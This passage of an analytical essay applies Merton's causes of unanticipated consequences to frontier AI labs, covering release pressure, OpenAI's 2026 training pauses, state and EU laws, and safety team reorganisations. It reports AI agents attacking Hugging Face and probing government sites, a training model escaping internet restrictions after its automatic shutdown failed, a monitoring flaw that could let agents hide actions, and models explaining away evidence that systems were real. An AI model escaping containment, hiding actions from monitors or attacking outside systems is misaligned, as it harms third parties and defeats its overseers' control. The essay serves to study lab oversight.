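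People who review an incident quickly can repeat the kind of error they are investigating. In July, Anthropic concluded that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, partly because the models had written that they thought the systems were simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September, after further experiments suggested that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away strong evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic had too readily accepted the models' statements about what they believed.

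The first search had also missed some of the relevant records. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious as these. Preparing for an outside investigation had exposed a gap in Anthropic's own, which is a good argument for involving outsiders. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, also investigated the models' behaviour in the OpenAI incident and published their own report.

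What one team learns does not automatically reach other teams, even within one company. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it should have paid closer attention to people who sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o. Thirteen months later, other OpenAI staff looked into a security alert and let the evaluation continue. A review of a chatbot's personality may not have seemed relevant to people who test models for hacking ability.

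### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators in some industries require one. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The incidents had already led the company to pause some training and start rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

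A safety case is useful mainly because its writers must state their assumptions and support them. A safety case for Anthropic's tests would have had to include the claim that the machines could not reach the internet, and anyone who asked for evidence of this would probably have found the open connection. AISI now applies the same idea to a single assumption by requiring staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

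The method has failed elsewhere. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had been completed not long before. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the document had missed serious fire hazards, and that many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. Merton's account of error covers both this habit of relying on past success and the wishful thinking.

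A lab can guard against this by having someone try to disprove the argument. Anthropic now asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check the network settings before every evaluation. The partners should also have the model try to break out of the test environment under close supervision, with no internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox.

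## Immediate interest and the pressure to release early

Merton's third cause, immediate interest, covers people who want the near result so badly that they do not consider later ones, even when they have the facts and could interpret them correctly. Someone desperate to open a restaurant before Christmas may sign the lease without asking what happens to the rent in the second year, though the lease states it and the landlord would have explained it.

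Merton conceded that interest can sharpen people's thinking. Anyone who badly wants something has a reason to study how to get it, so someone who wants the restaurant to earn money for ten years will read the lease carefully. He thought it was as wrong to assume that self-interested people always calculate as to assume that they never do. But strong desire also creates emotional bias, which can distort the calculation or prevent it.

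This concession complicates the usual complaint that AI labs rush. A company with billions of dollars at stake in a launch can afford to pay people to think about what comes afterwards. If it hurries anyway, it may have failed to foresee the later harm, or it may have foreseen it and hurried because it expected a rival to hurry. Merton's cause covers only the first case, because in the second the company knowingly accepted the harm.

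### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs are each about to finish a model and must choose between testing it fully and releasing it early. The table gives invented payoffs, with Lab A's first in each cell.

| | Lab B tests fully | Lab B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests fully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A releases early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B tests fully, Lab A gets 4 by releasing early and 3 by testing. If Lab B releases early, Lab A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by testing. Lab A does better by releasing early in both cases, and the same is true for Lab B. So both release early and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested fully. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

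Neither lab has overlooked anything. The executives could understand the table, agree that they are heading for the worse joint result, and still hurry. Showing that a lab hurried therefore doesn't prove that it acted from immediate interest in Merton's sense.

Now suppose that releasing early costs a lab 2 points, whatever the other lab does.

| | Lab B tests fully | Lab B releases early |
|---|---|---|
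| Lab A tests fully | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Lab A releases early | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Lab B tests, Lab A now gets 3 by testing and 2 by hurrying. If Lab B hurries, Lab A gets 1 by testing and 0 by hurrying. Full testing is now the better choice whatever Lab B does. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect, because a lab gains only 1 by hurrying before the penalty. Fines, lawsuits or lost customers could all serve as the penalty.

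A penalty on only one lab works badly. If only Lab A faces it, Lab A tests while Lab B releases early, so Lab A gets 1 and Lab B gets 4. Lab A is then worse off than if both had released early, which is why labs object to rules that don't apply to their competitors.

Real labs also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each lab tests fully until the other hurries, then hurries in every later round. A lab that hurries first gains 1 point in that round and loses 1 point in each later one, so it has no reason to hurry if the chance of another round is always at least one half. But this works only if each lab can see how long the other tested, and companies seldom publish that. A lab that believes the next model will decide the race also has little reason to care about later rounds.

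The game may also make labs that hurry look more justified than they are. If full testing takes one more week and the nearest rival is three months behind, there is no dilemma, and a manager who cites the competition as a reason to release early is mistaken or making an excuse.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date and that safety staff had squeezed their tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that the staff had completed the tests, but that time was tight and the company was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been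 stressful.

The party invitation is the best evidence for immediate interest, the cause Merton describes, because people who send invitations before the tests start may already be assuming the result. It is weak evidence, though, since a company can cancel a party and may plan one early only because rooms are hard to book. The tests suggest that someone did consider the risks, because a company entirely absorbed in its launch date would not have run them. Staff had also complained about the schedule. If the complaints reached the leaders who set the date, it seems more likely that they knowingly accepted thinner testing.

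It is also unclear what the missing weeks would have changed. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that a later analysis found GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standards for persuasion, meaning the ability to change people's minds. But OpenAI's August system card rated persuasion as a medium risk, and the company's framework allowed it to release models at that level. If another month of testing had produced the same rating, it would not have required OpenAI to stop the launch.

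In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that it had rushed GPT-4o out ahead of Google and cut months of safety testing to a week. OpenAI denied in court that it had caused the death. Even if the allegation about haste is true, more time for the same tests would probably have taught the company little about a distressed teenager's months of conversation, because the tests mainly covered dangers such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. With a longer schedule, someone might have proposed a different test, but that is a guess about how OpenAI would have chosen its tests.

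### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its newest models, down from several months in the past. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the testing. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said that they did not discover some dangerous abilities until two months in.

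OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency argument has some merit, because a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing. The argument is weaker for dangers that people find by exploring. A hundred testers working for one week put in more hours than ten working for two months, but the ten can build on what they learned in the first two weeks.

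The Financial Times reported criticism of OpenAI for testing earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI answered that the versions were basically identical. That may usually be true, but the GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed how much a few late adjustments can change a model's behaviour.

Heidecke's remark about balancing speed and thoroughness suggests that OpenAI considered both and accepted the trade-off, although a company facing criticism would want to give that impression whether or not it was true. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter schedules, and OpenAI clearly felt competitive pressure. Tangermann, a reporter for Futurism, described a "code red" memo in which Altman urged staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT while rivals gained ground. The memo is good evidence of a strong immediate interest, but not of what Altman had stopped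 thinking about.

The reports from 2024 and 2025 are also limited because neither newspaper identified a serious harm that longer testing would clearly have revealed. The reports show that OpenAI took more risk than some of its staff thought wise, but it remains unproven that haste also kept anyone from seeing the risks.

### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

A lab that weighs later costs should slow down when they rise, rather than carry on as a lab absorbed in its next launch would. Those costs rose sharply for OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and it paused.

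Shortly after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to the company. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could safely resume.

The other trigger was Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, the level below. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet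 stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would stay slow until the right safeguards were in place.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads that had not yet moved to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first. Fortune noted that work on customer products and other research continued, and that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before.

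OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the cost of the delay. The new monitoring is a continuing cost. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so monitoring $100 million of computing would cost roughly another $20 million.

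The caution over Astra turned out to be justified by OpenAI's own criteria. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded after further tests that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September, a research model in training got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It planned to start a new run rather than resume training the escaped model.

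IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the safety case for the run had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI therefore set a condition for restarting instead of a date. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then have testers attack the system again.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, no more than 11 days after the escape. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had used the time to bar internet access and have teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems before it resumed training.

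That is a real result for a pause of under two weeks, but it doesn't show that the pause was long enough. Reuters also reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

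### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI said it paused because of the danger, and the scope of the pauses fits that explanation. The company stopped the activities in which a model might break into something and restarted each one after securing it. In September it stopped the escaped model's run within hours, before the public knew about the escape, so embarrassment cannot explain that decision. It is also hard to explain why OpenAI discarded the model if it cared only about appearances, since it could have quietly resumed the same run.

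California law may have contributed in August, since it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. According to Fortune, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical threshold. That commitment may not have been legally binding, because OpenAI has a separate framework for its legal obligations. OpenAI had also begun restricting its models in July, before the Astra result, so the threshold cannot have caused the first restrictions.

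Reputation mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face attack was under way by September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company announced the September pause only hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. The timing looks like an attempt to reassure people. But a pause is an expensive way to do that, and it could also have alarmed investors who wanted new products.

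The August pause would have been a poor excuse for disappointing revenue at OpenAI, though some online commentators suspected it served as one. It could not explain weak results in the spring, and investors would have little reason to prefer a company that had lost control of its models to one that had sold less.

OpenAI faced pressure from its own staff to act. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first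 in AI safety standoff*). Several senior safety staff had already left. Staff pressure is hard to separate from the leaders' own views, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter too.

The but-for test favours danger as the cause. Without the attack on Hugging Face and the escape in September, OpenAI would have had nothing to repair, and senators and employees would have had much less to worry about. But most of the other pressures grew out of the same events, so the test cannot show that danger alone would have been enough. There is some reason to doubt that it would have been, since OpenAI had continued the evaluations before the attack despite the warnings in May and June.

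The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI was thinking beyond its immediate interests. The company gave up research time while its competitors kept working, without knowing how long repairs would take. In the game's terms, its agents' behaviour had created a penalty for hurrying without any new law.

They are weaker evidence about releases. Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum, but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that he also expected to release new models soon and said the August pause affected later ones. Giving up progress on a distant model is easier than missing a launch date that customers are waiting for. OpenAI was also responding to past incidents, whereas the question about a hurried launch is whether anyone considers harm that has not happened yet.

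Anthropic, its closest rival, maintained in mid-August that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. By early September, Nolan reported, Anthropic had revealed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents involving its own agents. Both companies stopped some work even though each risked losing customers to the other.

### Minimum testing periods

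A lab could reduce the pressure of a launch date by fixing a minimum testing period in advance, say 30 days from the moment the model is final. People would choose the length of the period when no particular launch was at stake. The rule would also make the lab consider later consequences, because someone would have to report at the end of the 30 days. A lab could also bar anyone from announcing a release date or sending invitations to a launch party until the tests are complete.

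A 30-day delay does not guarantee more testing, because a lab could run its usual three days of tests and leave the model idle for the other 27. Thirty days may also be too long for a minor update and much too short for a model with unfamiliar abilities. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took a similar view of the August pause. She thought pacing should mean giving labs enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay.

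OpenAI's condition for restarting in September was a standard of the kind Toner described, but OpenAI, which wanted to restart, also judged whether it had met the standard. A minimum period is cruder but much easier for an outsider to check. It seems sensible to require both a standard and a minimum period for a lab's most capable new models and to let minor updates through more quickly.

A lab that sets itself a voluntary minimum is still in Lab A's position when only Lab A bears the penalty. The lab can also abandon the minimum when a competitor is about to launch, or give itself permission to do so in advance, as some safety frameworks already do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses of 2026 were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI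 scaling risks*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, went further and said he wanted governments to immediately stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems.

### Laws that bind rivals alike

To address this problem, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by labs together with government measures that shift their incentives. Labs that try to arrange a slowdown among themselves risk breaking competition law, and TechSpot reported that public calls by Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Labs would not run that legal risk by obeying a statute that applied to all of them.

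Four laws come closest to setting common rules. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) outlines the three American laws. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois audits.

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Effect on release timing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | A report must accompany each new frontier model, but there is no minimum testing period |
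| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No minimum testing period |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The audit follows the calendar, not the launch |
| The EU AI Act, with enforcement powers over general models since August 2026 | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market |

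None of the American laws specifies how long a lab must test a model. New York came close with a bill, passed by its legislature in June 2025, that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law omits the ban. California's law has some indirect effect because a lab must carry out any pre-release tests it promises in its framework, though this also gives labs a reason to promise less.

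Incident reports and audits happen after the fact, but they can still affect a launch if executives expect to have to explain it later. Outsiders currently can't compare hurried releases with unhurried ones, but an auditor could do so by checking how long a lab tested each of its last ten models.

The European rules address timing most directly. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can comply with the Act. Companies that sign it commit to releasing a model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, and to giving evaluators adequate time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, about four times what OpenAI's staff reportedly had for GPT-4o. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

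The size of the penalties also matters. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and California up to $1 million for each violation. If one point in the game is worth $100 million, a $1 million fine reduces the payoff of releasing early by 0.01, but only a reduction of more than 1 would change the decision. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with sales of $30 billion, that would be $900 million, or 9 points. But the fine would punish a breach of the rules, such as inadequate evaluation, so a lab that met the rules quickly could still release as early as it liked.

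Objectors worry about the cost of compliance. President Trump argued in his December 2025 executive order that different rules in every state make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The California and New York laws partly address this by reserving their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If compliance cost such a developer $10 million a year, that would be less than 2 per cent of its revenue. Delaying a release could cost far more than paperwork, but these laws cause little delay. The complaint about inconsistency is stronger, since a lab now has 15 days to report an incident to one state and 72 hours to report it to the other.

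The other common objection concerns foreign rivals. In September 2026, after OpenAI's second pause, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led China by a lot, Condon reported. The game supports the worry behind this remark, because a rule that binds only Lab A can leave Lab B with the market. But a large lead also weakens the case for hurrying, since a country that is many months ahead can test for 20 business days and still be ahead.

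These laws also reach some foreign companies. The EU AI Act applies to any developer that offers its models in the European market, so a Chinese lab that sells there faces the same rules as OpenAI. Regulators would find it much harder to restrain a lab that publishes its weights online and has no office or customers in Europe. OpenAI has therefore argued for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate on keeping it safe, but the agreement sets no testing period for either country's labs.

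## Safety team changes and who in a company foresees what

Merton's causes assume an actor who either foresees a result or does not. A company employs many people who know different things, so the claim that a lab foresaw a harm can mean several things. It could mean that an engineer predicted the harm, that the executive who approved the release knew about it, or that a warning reached a point where the company's own rules required somebody to answer it. Dissolving a safety team can change who in the company hears of a danger.

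### What it means for a company to know something

American courts have faced this problem in criminal cases against companies. In 1987, a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report a customer's cash withdrawals to the government. The customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 by handing over several smaller cheques at once. The court approved a jury instruction that if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

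That rule makes sense for assigning blame, because otherwise a company could protect itself by keeping its employees from sharing what they know. But it is a poor guide to foresight, since a company can know something in the court's sense even if no employee has combined the facts.

Each employee may even be acting sensibly. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a lab's new agent is dangerous, and three teams each notice one odd thing about it. Each oddity is four times as likely to appear if the agent is dangerous as if it is harmless, and the three are independent. The odds of danger are then:

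knowing one oddity: (5 ÷ 95) × 4 = 0.21, or a probability of about 17 per cent

knowing all three: (5 ÷ 95) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 3.4, or about 77 per cent

If stopping the agent is worthwhile only when danger is more likely than not, each team is right to carry on given what it knows, although anyone who knew all three facts would stop. None of the teams has made an error in Merton's sense, but whoever decided how they share information may have. OpenAI's scattered warnings before the attack on Hugging Face fit this pattern.

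An engineer's unread memo warning of a harm does not show that the company accepted that harm, because the executive who made the decision may never have heard of it.

### When following the procedure becomes the goal

A warning can also get lost in a company that has a procedure for handling it. Merton's 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" describes goal displacement, in which people come to treat a rule as an end in itself. An organisation needs predictable staff, so it trains them to follow its rules strictly and rewards them for doing so. In time they stop asking what the rules are for, and "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value." This strictness usually makes the organisation efficient, but it makes the organisation fail when staff apply the rules to a case that nobody foresaw when the rules were written.

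Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived in the United States continuously for five years. They counted his time in Antarctica as an absence, though he had been with an American expedition on a ship flying the American flag. In the text reprinted in *Sociological Theory*, Merton notes that general rules oblige officials to sort individual problems into categories and treat them by category.

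A safety team could similarly come to treat completing a set of tests as its purpose, even though the tests cover only the dangers their authors thought of. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 looks a little like this, since OpenAI launched it on good scores despite its testers' unease. But OpenAI's review describes people weighing scores against impressions, which suggests they remembered what the tests were for. No public document from a frontier lab shows a clear case of goal displacement, and outsiders would struggle to recognise one, because following a procedure mindlessly produces the same paperwork as following it with care.

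Goal displacement is best understood as one way that habit leads to error, so it does not add a sixth cause to Merton's list. It is also a good argument for closing a separate safety team. If one team is responsible for safety, engineers elsewhere may treat its approval as a formality, and they might take safety more seriously if the team's members worked among them. But the safety staff would then work for managers with launch dates to meet, and meeting those dates may replace safety as the goal.

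### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. The team was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

That promise was smaller than it sounded. If the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and had 1,000 two years later, the team's 20 units would be 2 per cent of the total.

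The team reportedly did not get even that. In May 2024, Fortune cited about half a dozen people who said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power, and that the team had never come close to using 20 per cent. The low usage is weak evidence of a broken promise, because only ten of the 48 months it covered had passed. The refusals are stronger evidence, since a company that meant to keep the promise would have had little reason to turn down a team so far below its allowance.

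Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's public criticism of the company. He wrote that his team had struggled for computing power and that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for quite some time. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help the company achieve its safety goals.

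OpenAI said it dissolved the team to improve its safety work. The documented results are that the team ceased to exist and its leaders went elsewhere. It is fairly safe to infer that research on controlling very capable systems also slowed, because a team with less computing power runs fewer experiments. OpenAI's leaders almost certainly accepted that slowdown. Leike had raised objections with them, and anyone who refuses a research team the computers it asks for knows that it will do less research.

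OpenAI's leaders may not have foreseen how many safety researchers would leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) in August that the number of people working there on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can, had fallen from about 30 to about 16. If that is right, the departures weakened OpenAI's argument for spreading safety researchers through the company, which works only if they stay. The departures are the most plausible unanticipated consequence in the sequence, but no published document shows what the leaders expected.

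Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about the risks of such systems. He left the company because he distrusted it, so his account needs corroboration. Such an effect would matter mainly to outsiders, since staff who cannot publish a warning can still give it to their managers.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI closed a second team, AGI Readiness, that October. The team advised on how prepared the company and society were for more capable AI. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported the departure of its leader, Miles Brundage. Brundage said he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. OpenAI supported his decision and moved the team's members to other groups.

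In his farewell post, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for artificial general intelligence, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he read them correctly, they knew about the gap when they closed the team that studied it, which suggests that they accepted it. But the company may have thought that the team's members could do the work better in other groups once their leader left, and Brundage expected to achieve more from outside. His departure took some foresight out of the company, and he could then speak more freely but could no longer read internal documents.

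OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024, a month before that closure, to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". A spokesperson attributed the change to routine reorganisations at a fast-moving company.

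This closure probably mattered least for safety. The team's seven members promoted the mission and did not run the tests used to decide whether a model is fit for release, and the explanation that the change was routine is believable for a group that small. It is harder to believe that the futurist role gave long-term questions a secure place at OpenAI, because Achiam had left the company by August.

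### OpenAI's changes of 2026

The changes that summer affected people who did run the tests. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024 and whose work had included the evaluations for dangerous abilities, was leaving after the restructuring. Saachi Jain became interim head while the company looked for a permanent replacement.

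In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) repeated that report in *OpenAI preparedness team*, then added OpenAI's denial. The company said the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The newspaper and OpenAI agreed that the work had been divided by subject but disagreed about whether there was still a team.

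Whether anyone still sees all the evidence matters more than the label. Constantin argued that no single team now sees it all. Jain might, but only if the three leaders tell her about oddities that seem minor within their own subjects. In the earlier calculation, a leader who knows of one oddity would put the risk at 17 per cent, and might not think the oddity worth reporting.

The dates do not support blaming this reorganisation for the attack on Hugging Face. The first warnings came in May and June, when Heidecke still held his post and nobody had reported any division of Preparedness. OpenAI had a dedicated team then, but the warnings still were not brought together. OpenAI said the reorganisation was meant to streamline the company before it sold shares to the public. It is unknown whether more warnings get lost under the new structure than under the old one.

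Several other people with safety responsibilities left around this time. Axios listed Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, who had been head of ethics for less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described such exits as part of a wider turnover that included the head of the revenue organisation, so the company is less likely to have been singling out safety staff. The combined loss of experience may still be serious, since Agarwal, for example, had worked on ChatGPT's launch and knew what its testers had missed.

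In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company accused them of violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied that the firings were about safety concerns. Korbak wrote that the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni thought the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

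The three fired researchers addressed an open letter to OpenAI's internal safety bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes their fear that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Without the messages sent to METR, an outsider cannot tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. Whoever was right, any company that dismisses people over contact with an outside investigator should expect others to become more guarded, and deterring leaks is presumably part of the point. The only evidence that colleagues also became reluctant to raise legitimate concerns comes from the people OpenAI fired, but if that did happen, the company probably accepted the risk.

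### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

Other companies had made similar changes before OpenAI did. In March 2023, Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and around seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. At the time of the reorganisation, John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice-president, told staff that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. He also said the company wanted more of the responsible AI work done inside product teams.

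Unlike OpenAI's sequence, this case includes a written forecast from before a launch. The team had warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could imitate living artists and damage their livelihoods. Employees told Platformer that the company did not adopt the safeguards they proposed, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address their concerns. Either way, Microsoft had read the warning, so it accepted whatever risk to artists remained. A company that closes a team like this may lose such warnings, because product designers with a deadline might not write them.

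Yet Microsoft's safety staff grew. The company counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in 2023, 129 of them full-time, and a year later it reported more than 400, over half of them full-time. These are Microsoft's own figures, and a head count does not measure influence, but the increase shows that a company can close a team and still put more people on the work.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most members to the group that built its generative AI products. A spokesperson said this would help the company scale up its efforts. The effect of the move on Meta's models is undocumented.

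Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all gave much the same reason for spreading safety staff across other teams. They may have independently discovered that it works, or they may have found an explanation that could justify any cut to a safety team. To tell which, one would need to know how many of the transferred staff still worked on safety a year later and whether they could still delay a product, but outsiders do not have that information.

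### Whether the changes made models less safe

Nobody has shown that these reorganisations made models less safe. A proper test would compare the same lab with and without the team, or at least many labs over many releases. It would also need a measure of safety that stayed constant while the models changed. GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises better than GPT-4o did, although OpenAI had closed two safety teams in between. GPT-5 might have done better still if the teams had remained, or the teams might have made no difference to the result.

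Resignations are easy to cite as evidence because they are public and dated. *The Safety Exodus* treats their timing as a sign that companies are systematically dismantling their internal safety structures, but two of its examples don't show that anyone dismantled a safety team. Mrinank Sharma resigned in February 2026 as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI that week over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT.

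Former employees' silence is also weak evidence that all was well. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away shares that former employees had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised after Vox reported on the papers, and OpenAI dropped the threat. Some of those who left before then may have kept quiet about their concerns to avoid losing their shares.

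### Protected budgets and a line to the board

A lab that wants its safety team to survive a busy year could protect the team's computing budget. Judging by the Superalignment promise, the lab should define that budget as a fixed share of current computing power, so that it grows with the company, and publish what the team requested and received each quarter. Even then, managers could meet the quota by relabelling ordinary product research as safety work, or the team could run pointless experiments to use up its share, which would be a clear case of goal displacement. Publishing refused requests would avoid some of this, because a refusal is harder to relabel than the total computing power used.

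A budget helps a team find problems, but the team must also be able to report them to someone with authority. If the team can reach the board only through the executive who wants to launch, that executive can soften or withhold the warning. In September 2024, OpenAI gave the board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a launch until the company had addressed safety concerns. The fired researchers sent their letter to that committee after they had lost their jobs. Regular meetings between the committee and the safety staff, without executives present, would let the committee hear concerns earlier.

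Directors who receive every warning may also have too many to assess. If a committee receives forty warnings before every launch, it needs someone to sort them, and that person can suppress one as easily as an executive could. A board also cannot always enforce its decisions. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, and he returned within days.

### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53 now gives staff a legal way to raise concerns when a manager is unresponsive. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and pass reports to their officers and directors at least every quarter, which gives staff an indirect line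 to the board.

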